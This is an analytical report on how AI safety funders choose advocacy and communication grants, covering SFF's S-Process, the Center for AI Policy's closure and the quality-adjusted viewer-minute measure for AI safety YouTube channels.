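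The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) built its S-Process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In that round, SFF added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's numbers and accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million. The other recommenders were split into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, one on freedom and one on fairness, but they could fund applications from any track. The table shows grants, in thousands of dollars, to some organizations that communicate with the public or poll it.

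| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
| Civic AI Security Program | 114 | 391 | 5 | 91 | 600 |
| Center for Humane Technology | 344 | 92 | 0 | 32 | 468 |

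The three recommenders in the freedom track accounted for 97 percent of MIRI's grant. Two of the six recommenders in the main track, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI. In the earlier round, recommenders couldn't fund a group if they had a conflict of interest, and a similar rule may explain why the main track gave MIRI so little. The Tarbell Center got more than half of its money from the average, which suggests that many recommenders liked it but few ranked it first.

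All five grants were for general support, so the groups could spend them on other work too. SFF published the amounts but not its reasons for the grants. Most of MIRI's grant, $1.39 million, was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave.

Since so few people can decide a grant, it matters who they are. Three of the six people named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025. SFF tells rejected applicants that different people, who may have different opinions, will probably review their project in a later round.

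### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund relies even more on individual judgment. Its regranting program gives selected people budgets that they can spend on projects without persuading a committee. Other donors can give directly to projects on its website.

According to Levine, a large funder might like such an arrangement because it can make one large grant to someone better placed to judge five small, similar grants, instead of evaluating them itself. A regrantor may back a friend or make a mistake that a colleague would have caught. But Manifund's grants are small on average, so each mistake wastes fairly little money.

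Manifund's donors can explain their decisions on a project's public page, as Josh Thorsteinson did when he made a small donation to the nonprofit Evitable. But the reasons SFF's recommenders gave MIRI $1.6 million are not public.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went through several of these procedures as an applicant. It told congressional staff about catastrophic risks from AI and proposed a law that would require developers of the most advanced systems to get a license and independent evaluations. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with staffers, and three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills. SFF supported the center more than once, but the center ran out of money and closed in 2025, after five funders had turned down its requests.

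| Funder | What the Center heard |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Its counterfactual impact didn't clear the "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It had good policy ideas, but its political skill and lobbying record were in doubt |
| Longview Philanthropy | It did good work, but there were more promising AI policy projects than Longview's donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard rejection. A manager later worried that it confused unreliable AI with AI that might kill everyone |
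| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One recommender preferred other policy groups, and another mainly deferred to people in Washington |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant |

Money for 501(c)(4) groups is scarce partly because of the tax rules, and many foundations and corporate matching programs can't give to them. Open Philanthropy also pointed out that an ordinary nonprofit could do much of what the Center did well, such as developing policy and educating policymakers. A project that only informs the public can avoid the high bar by organizing as a 501(c)(3).

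A former employee's account suggests that the funders had other reasons to doubt the Center. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders told the employee that these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. The employee still thought the bar for funding advocacy was too high, and estimated that advocacy received about 2.5 percent of AI safety spending, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 percent.

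### Green-Lowe's criticism

Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, published a long criticism of the funders in 2025. He had an obvious stake, since they had just declined to fund his organization, and he said he would return to the work full-time if money became available. But he also printed the main refusal letters and gave the five funders an advance copy so they could correct errors, which makes his account easier to check than most complaints from rejected applicants.

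His main objection was that the funders didn't score applications against written criteria. In its letter, for example, Open Philanthropy mentioned "political aptitudes" without explaining what good ones would look like or how the Center compared with the groups that got money. He wrote that he still didn't know how many meetings, press mentions or changes to bills the funders expected for $2 million. If he had known in 2023, he might have turned down the work or planned it differently.

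He contrasted this with his five years of running competitions for homelessness grants. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to two for helping them increase their income. Independent judges scored what couldn't be counted, and the organizers averaged their ratings and published the results. He would let funders overrule a score if they wrote down why.

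Green-Lowe also argued that the funders' staff knew too little about politics. Across the five grant teams, he found one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each of the ten as 15 percent of one, which gave the equivalent of five advocates. A similar calculation gave the equivalent of 19 researchers.

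These figures are rough because he worked from LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, left out SFF's anonymous recommenders, and included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. But researchers outnumber advocates however the five borderline cases are classified, by about two to one if all are advocates and almost nine to one if all are researchers.

It is harder to show that the funders' backgrounds biased their decisions. Green-Lowe thought researchers fund other researchers because they understand and like their work. But the field began as a research project when few politicians were interested in AI, which could explain both whom the funders hired and what they paid for. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its way of working might leave decisions to an insulated group who reinforced one another's views.

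Other applicants had similar complaints. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years' experience as a public advocate, spent several weeks discussing an AI safety communication project with Open Philanthropy, which then turned him down without a detailed explanation. Apart Research wrote that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts.

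### How the funders answer

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would exploit explicit targets. If a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, groups would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staffers. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He pointed out that restaurants know in advance that an inspector will check for clean floors and expired food, and the checks still make meals safer.

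Green-Lowe could point to several foundations that publish formal criteria, so a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund was wrong to doubt that any functioning fund had them. Toner makes a better case for relying on judgment, accepting that criteria are possible but arguing that an expert with few formal requirements can find good projects that a checklist would miss.

Another manager once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms". Preventing one micro-doom means lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, so a project that lowered it by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100. The manager later dropped the idea after concluding that nobody can make such estimates correctly and that funders mostly have to make their best guess.

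Green-Lowe answered that if funders can't estimate even roughly how much good a project does, they should stop choosing between projects and support every plausible one in the best category, which he thought was advocacy. This doesn't follow, because a funder who can't estimate the effect of one advocacy group will have just as much trouble estimating that of advocacy as a whole, and would need the same kind of judgment to prefer advocacy to research.

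The simplest reply was that funders had too little money for all the good applicants. If so, a funder can reject a group without thinking badly of it, as Longview did. Funders also worried that clumsy advocacy could make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while a useless research paper only wastes money. The former employee accepted that this risk justifies a higher bar for advocacy, but not one as high as the Center faced, because AI would become a political issue with or without safety groups.

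One reader commenting on the employee's account wondered whether funders were reluctant to pressure AI companies because some leading figures in the movement had financial ties to those companies. The employee doubted that profit was the reason and thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to behave responsibly. Another commenter noted that SFF, which had funded the Center, also supports PauseAI.

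The funders had begun to hire political staff by the time Green-Lowe wrote. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political specialist in April 2025, shortly after it decided against funding the Center, and Longview advertised for an expert on US AI policy that June. Green-Lowe considered this far too little, because he wanted the large funders to hire at least ten political advocates and ten grantmakers from traditional foundations.

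Coefficient and the super PACs that support AI safety now have more money, so funders can no longer justify rejecting a good communication project solely by citing a lack of money in the field. Lobbying groups still have fewer donors to ask because the tax rules haven't changed.

### Would written criteria help?

Clear criteria would save applicants time even if they didn't improve funders' decisions. A filmmaker who knows that a funder wants arguments on both sides can change the film or apply elsewhere. Coefficient's six considerations already help, but an applicant still can't tell whether a strong record makes up for a weak theory of change.

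Better decisions are harder to achieve, because a funder can improve its criteria only by seeing which projects succeed. A housing program can award points for what its funder wants, such as apartments, and see the results within a year. A communication project's views and subscribers are only distantly related to preventing extinction. A scoring system based on views would have rewarded Drew Spartz for putting "murder" in a title. Funders could add points for accuracy and for reaching the right audience, which a measure called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute is meant to account for, but someone would still have to judge both.

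Someone also has to choose the weights. Suppose a campaign scores 5 for reach and 2 for accuracy, while a documentary scores 3 and 4. With equal weights they tie at 7. If reach counts double, the campaign wins by 12 to 10, and if accuracy counts double, the documentary wins by 11 to 9. The scores don't determine which weights are right, but they make it clear that the choice depends on them. Colleagues can then argue about how much accuracy matters, and notice if they judge a friend's project by a different standard than a stranger's.

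Green-Lowe estimated that if Open Philanthropy spent 5 percent of its overhead on this work, it would have at least $600,000 a year for it, enough for a couple of full-time staff. He suggested that smaller donors hire an analyst for about three months for around $50,000, which he thought could start to make sense with a budget of $100,000. A donor with that budget would need the analyst to make the remaining $50,000 do twice as much good just to break even. With a budget of $1 million, the analyst would have to improve the grants by only about 5 percent.

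Funders can also test their judgment without waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe. Coefficient's investigators already make predictions about their grants. If they gave 50 predictions a 70 percent chance each, about 35 should come true. If only 20 did, the investigators were badly overconfident. Publishing the totals would let outsiders check this without singling out any grantee. A funder could also have two people review some applications independently. If they often disagreed, that would show that an applicant's chances depend heavily on who reads the application.

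Neither check can show whether the grants made a difference. To find out, a funder could hold a lottery among the applications just above and just below its threshold, where it has little confidence in its ranking. Two years later, it would compare the projects that won the lottery with those that lost. If most of the losing projects had found money elsewhere and reached just as many people, the funder's grants to borderline projects would have made little difference.

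## Measuring what a dollar of communication buys

Funders who compare communication projects by judgment alone can't tell how much better one video is than another, or whether either is worth its price. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to quantify the cost-effectiveness of individual channels. Marcus Abramovitch is a Manifund regrantor, and Austin Chen works on Manifund's grant programs. They wanted public calculations like those of GiveWell, which estimates how much good global health charities do per dollar. They started with YouTube because its viewing figures are the easiest to get.

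Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the result by a channel's cost gives QAVM per dollar. The first three factors multiply to the number of minutes people spent watching. The other three are judgments:

- Audience quality: how valuable the average viewer is, compared with a random person anywhere in the world, who counts as 1. Viewers who are influential, rich, very able or about to choose a career count for more. Normal values run from 0.1 to 100 and mostly fall between 1 and 10.
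- Fidelity: how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, who has been making them for about ten years. If a funder would trade five minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.2. Normal values run from 0.01 to 10.
- Alignment: how closely the message matches what the funder most wants to say, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. A funder who wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give a video about a pause 0.5.

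Two videos with the same viewing time and alignment could differ a million-fold in score even with both weights in their normal ranges. The weights Abramovitch used were less extreme. Their product was 0.1 for one creator's TikTok clips and 12 for Miles, so a minute spent watching Miles still counted 120 times as much as a minute spent watching those clips.

### Costs and benchmarks

Abramovitch counted people's time as well as their spending, since someone who works unpaid could be doing something else and will probably want a salary eventually. He subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors.

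| Channel | Cost counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations (animated explainers) | $4.4 million | The channel's own total; an estimate from public grants had come to about $3.5 million |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | A guess of $100,000 a year for ten years |
| Cognitive Revolution (podcast) | $250,000 | $750,000 over two years, less $500,000 in revenue |
| AI Species (Drew Spartz) | $200,000 | $100,000 in spending and a year of Spartz's time |
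| AI in Context, first long video | $126,000 | $50,750 in direct costs and about $75,200 in staff time |

Subtracting revenue makes sense for a donor who only wants to know how much money a channel needs, but it can distort comparisons between channels. If Cognitive Revolution's revenue rose from $500,000 to $740,000, its net cost would fall to $10,000 and its score would rise 25-fold, even if viewing time stayed the same. Abramovitch admitted that the podcast's revenue "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

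Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about three cents for a 15-second view, or 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million American viewers, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar.

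These benchmarks are in minutes that haven't been adjusted for quality, so they can't be compared directly with 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch suggested an audience weight of 3 for the Super Bowl, which gives the advertisement 24 QAVM per dollar, a sixth to a twelfth of what a good channel produces. But he and Chen had also considered weighting viewers by income, which would give the average American a weight of 7 and the advertisement more than 50 QAVM per dollar. A good channel would then produce three to six times as much as the advertisement. The difference would be larger if the benchmarks included the cost of making the advertisement or video.

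### One channel, worked through

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for about 31.6 million minutes. At a cost of $1 million, that is 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, because his videos are the standard, and his alignment is also 1. Any adjustment to the 31.6 figure therefore comes almost entirely from the audience weight.

| Audience weight | Where the weight comes from | QAVM per dollar |
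|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random person anywhere in the world | 32 |
| 4 | Abramovitch's weight for Rational Animations | 126 |
| 7 | The average American, weighted by income | 221 |
| 12 | Abramovitch's weight for Miles | 379 |

Miles scores above the range for good channels with a weight of 12, but below it with the weight that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations.

Abramovitch chose 12 after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met all but about four of the respondents at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social evening. Their answers show that Miles is well known in those circles, but not that his average viewer resembles the people there. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, objected in the comments that Miles came to mind first mainly because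 he had been making such videos the longest.

The three careers are better evidence, though people don't reliably remember what influenced them. If Miles's videos produced only those three careers, each career cost about $333,000. The true cost is probably lower, because Abramovitch can't have met everyone Miles influenced.

### Wrong data

Miles replied to the post, subtitled *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, that people had watched his channel for 46 million minutes, not 31.6 million. He estimated another 97 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and put his total funding at only about $300,000. By his calculation, Abramovitch had understated Miles's cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, and the score should have been around 5,000 instead of 379.

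Chen defended the $1 million figure by saying it was meant to include Miles's unpaid time. If that is right, only the viewing figures need correcting, and the score rises to between about 1,400 and 1,700. That score is still generous to Miles, because it credits him with all the minutes people watched of his Computerphile videos but leaves out what Computerphile spent on them.

The estimate for Trazzi's TikTok clips had a similar problem. Abramovitch had multiplied the clips' views by their average length and an assumed share watched, which gave about a tenth of the true viewing time. He had also put the cost at $24,000, while Trazzi counted only the $8,000 for four weeks of grant-funded work. Trazzi's corrections raised the score from 18 to 389. Trazzi first called both figures quality-adjusted, but they match unadjusted minutes per dollar, and he later used the 18 that way. Abramovitch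 replied that Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks, so the cost should be $26,000, which gives 160 minutes per dollar.

They also disagreed about the weights. Abramovitch thought clips from other people's interviews were a poor way to get a message across, and gave them an overall weight of 0.1. Trazzi argued for a weight of 1, saying that most of the watch time came from clips several minutes long and that 61 percent of his audience was over 35. The same clips at the same cost therefore score 16 or 160, depending on whose weight a donor accepts.

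Abramovitch's scores for podcasts may be too high. Where a creator sent no data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33 percent of each video, but Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged 12 percent. If that is typical, podcast scores based on the 33 percent assumption should fall by almost two-thirds. Abramovitch also credited FLI's podcast with 17 million views, the total for FLI's whole channel. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast, and most of the rest came from three short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war.

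Paid promotion can inflate estimates of viewing time even more. If YouTube shows someone 15 seconds of an hour-long podcast as an advertisement and counts it as a view, the 33 percent assumption gives 20 minutes of watching, 80 times the real figure. Abramovitch saw no problem with promotion, because the money spent on it is included in the channel's costs. That is reasonable when creators supply their real viewing times, but people who didn't choose a video are probably less interested in it and should get a lower audience weight.

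### What a minute is worth

The formula counts the hundredth minute someone watches the same as the first. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The hour-long video scores slightly higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure which of the two he would choose, but he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. He asked readers whether a video of a minute or less had ever made them do anything.

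The answer changes greatly if later minutes count for less. Suppose the value of a viewing grows with the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched. Two minutes are worth 1.1 and an hour is worth 4.1, so the short video produces 110 million units, almost seven times the long one's 16 million.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, followed by AI in Context with 36. Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5. When Dickens combined views and minutes by taking their geometric mean, AI in Context came first and the clips fell to fifth.

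Spartz suggested looking at what advertisers pay, since they also want to influence viewers. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per 1,000 views, and his 10-minute video about $4. The longer video earned less than twice as much per view for four times the length, which suggests that extra minutes are worth less. He also said that views of very short videos are worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers than views of long ones, which counts against ranking videos by views alone. But advertisers want customers, and a short clip that sells few products might still be good at telling someone for the first time that researchers fear extinction.

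### The next dollar

A channel's average cost-effectiveness can be a poor guide to its next video. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) reports that 80,000 Hours expected the channel's first long video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. The second cost slightly more and got 2.7 million, still far above those expectations. Including staff time, an hour of watching cost $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second. A funder who predicted the second result from the first would have expected more than three times as much watching per dollar as the video delivered.

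Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, although funders need to know what additional money will buy. He also left out most of the risk that a new channel will fail. A funder who backs ten beginners also pays for the ones that fail, and a list of established channels mostly omits those. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, which ranked third from last, made the opposite complaint, that a young show should get credit for the chance that it becomes very popular. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would argue for a higher estimate.

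FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* estimates what extra money would achieve for 18 funding proposals. In the summer of 2026, the company's AI forecaster estimated each proposal's chance of achieving a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or all of it. For ControlAI, the outcome was 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US supporting its campaign statements.

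| Proposal | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with the full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Evitable | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% |
| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 7% | 15% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

The Tarbell Center was the most likely of the 18 to succeed without the donor's money, so the money would have helped it little. A donor who looked only at the chance of success would still have ranked it near the top. The forecasts also suggest that early money matters most. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 percentage points to its chance of success, or six for every $100,000, while the next $750,000 adds 16, or about two for every $100,000.

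The forecasts come from a company that sells the tool, and nobody can check them until 2029. The outcomes also differ too much in importance to compare a point for one group with a point for another. For video, the main limit is that FutureSearch left out *Doom Debates* and other projects aimed at awareness. It counted only outcomes in which an outsider takes a costly public action because of the project's work, so informing an audience didn't qualify.

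### Counting actions instead of minutes

One commenter compared viewer-minutes to mosquito nets: charities count the nets they hand out, but their aim is to prevent malaria. Abramovitch agreed that funders really want engagement, career changes, protests and letters to governments.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, published within two weeks of the original post, Trazzi (2025) argued that funders should therefore count actions. His main example was a video on the small channel Siliconversations that promised a "17-second trick" and was devoted to urging viewers to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organizations, many fewer emails,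 which implies fewer than 0.15 per 100 views.

Trazzi's proposed score drops video length and adds three factors:

Score = views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment × actions per view × neglectedness × originality

Neglectedness is higher for a type of video the field lacks, and originality is higher for a new idea than for the fifth video about the same report. His example is *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd that got about 500,000 views and that he believes cost less than $20,000. He thinks someone who has watched five videos about one forecast will learn more from the film than from a sixth.

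Actions per view is the most useful addition, because someone can count emails or clicks without judging quality. Neglectedness and originality would add two more weights that people could dispute. But multiplying by actions gives a score of zero to a video that doesn't ask viewers to do anything, even if a future researcher first hears of the subject there. Trazzi saw this problem and called a score based on immediate action a bit short-sighted. He preferred to compare videos of the same kind, such as one technical podcast with another.

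80,000 Hours has also struggled to say what its videos achieve. Messinger guesses that an hour of video is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour reading the organization's website. At $0.11 to $0.39 per hour of video, matching the value of one hour of reading would cost between $0.33 and $117. Messinger says even the low estimate compares reasonably well with other programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. The team had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behavior, and it wasn't sure what to ask viewers to do.

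### Later versions of the measure

Abramovitch planned to extend the measure to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare communication with research and lobbying. In April 2026, Chen wrote in a reply to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) that Manifund was not preparing any more analyses. In the same discussion, he said the large funders gain little by publishing their own estimates, since they will have money either way and publishing would expose them to criticism. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, added that AI changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date.

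A Berkeley economics student asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test the measure on real viewers. The student would hold eight screenings for ten people each, have three trained raters score about 50 videos, and ask four experts to check the scoring rules. This would clearly improve on one person's judgment of fidelity. But 80 people who come to a screening in Berkeley aren't typical of YouTube's audience, and the plan has no comparison group that watches something else.

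Fundraisers have used viewing minutes per dollar without adjusting for quality. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives potential applicants and supporters a figure of about 120 minutes per dollar. Chen, who helped invent the measure, later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, so he also raises money for the kind of work the measure evaluates. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) reports that the fellowship's first 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. Those figures don't include viewing time or cost, so a donor can't use them to calculate QAVM per dollar.

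### From a dollar to a law

QAVM covers only the beginning of the path from a donation to a policy, so a fuller estimate needs several more steps. The table follows one theory of change, in which a video persuades members of the public and some of them later write to a legislator. Its values are based on evidence where it exists and are guesses otherwise.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
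|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views per dollar | 5 | 15 | 55 | Good: Rational Animations, then AI in Context's second and first long videos |
| Viewers who change their minds | 1% | 3% | 7% | Partial: the high value is from an experiment with text about jobs |
| Changed minds that last two months | 5% | 20% | 50% | Weak: experiments on other messages found anything from no lasting effect to most of it lasting a month |
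| People still persuaded who write to a legislator | 0.5% | 2% | 7% | Partial: 2% of ControlAI's supporters act on a typical email; 7% of people who said they would sign a petition did so |
| Messages needed to win one legislator's signature | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | One British estimate |
| Signatures that lead to a law | – | – | – | None |

The estimate of messages per signature comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which attributes about 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters to more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers. Some of those supporters might have signed anyway, so the low column uses a higher number of messages per signature.

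With a grant of $1 million, the three columns give the following results, if every view comes from a different person.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 5 million | 15 million | 55 million |
| Changed minds | 50,000 | 450,000 | 3.9 million |
| Minds still changed after two months | 2,500 | 90,000 | 1.9 million |
| Messages to legislators | 13 | 1,800 | 135,000 |
| Legislators who sign | 0.001 | 0.9 | 135 |

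The highest estimate is about 100,000 times the lowest. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because the five steps are unlikely to all go badly, or all go well, at once. Suppose each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and overestimating by a factor of two is as likely as underestimating by a factor of two. The combined 90 percent range then runs from about 0.03 to 5.5 legislators' signatures per million dollars spent on videos, a 180-fold difference.

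By the same figures, a lasting change of mind costs $400 in the low column, $11 in the middle one and $0.52 in the high one. The Existential Risk Observatory's own numbers imply a cost of only 2 to 4 cents. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post, the Observatory's founder reported 254 minutes of reading per dollar, based on reading times of 57 seconds for a short article and 123 for a long one, and said that 22 percent of readers changed their minds lastingly. He conceded that his audience figures, which rest mainly on newspaper circulation, might be too high.

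The table doesn't show how signatures lead to a law, but the guesses ControlAI's leaders made about a ban on superintelligence cover the whole path from spending to law. If the chance of a ban without ControlAI's work is close to zero, their guesses imply that each of the first ten percentage points of added chance costs $5 million a year, and each of the next twenty costs $22.5 million a year. These estimates are only as reliable as the gut feeling they are based on.

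Asking viewers to write to a legislator while they are still watching lets them act before the video's persuasive effect fades. At the rate Siliconversations achieved, 15 million views would produce 375,000 emails, about 200 times the 1,800 in the middle column. The true number would be lower, because a small channel's loyal viewers are probably much readier to act than 15 million strangers. The Rational Animations video suggests an upper limit of about 21,000 emails for a large audience, so the number could still be far above 1,800. The chain also leaves out viewers who change careers and journalists who repeat the argument to their own readers, and either could matter more than the emails.

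Uncertainty about the later steps matters less when a funder compares two similar videos. If both make the same request to the same kind of audience, the unknown chance that a signature leads to a law affects both equally, so it doesn't change which is better. QAVM is therefore reasonable for choosing between two YouTube explainers if the creators supply their real viewing times. A donor can't use it to choose between an explainer and a lobbyist, because the lobbyist's work starts several steps closer to a law.

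The estimate with the widest range in the chain is the share of persuaded people who write to a legislator, and it is also among the cheapest to narrow. ControlAI could give each video its own link and publish how many viewers used it. Trazzi suggested a looser version of this when he asked the group to report the traffic from each collaboration. A follow-up email two months later could ask the same people to act again. If these data determined the share exactly, the overall 180-fold range would shrink to about 90-fold.
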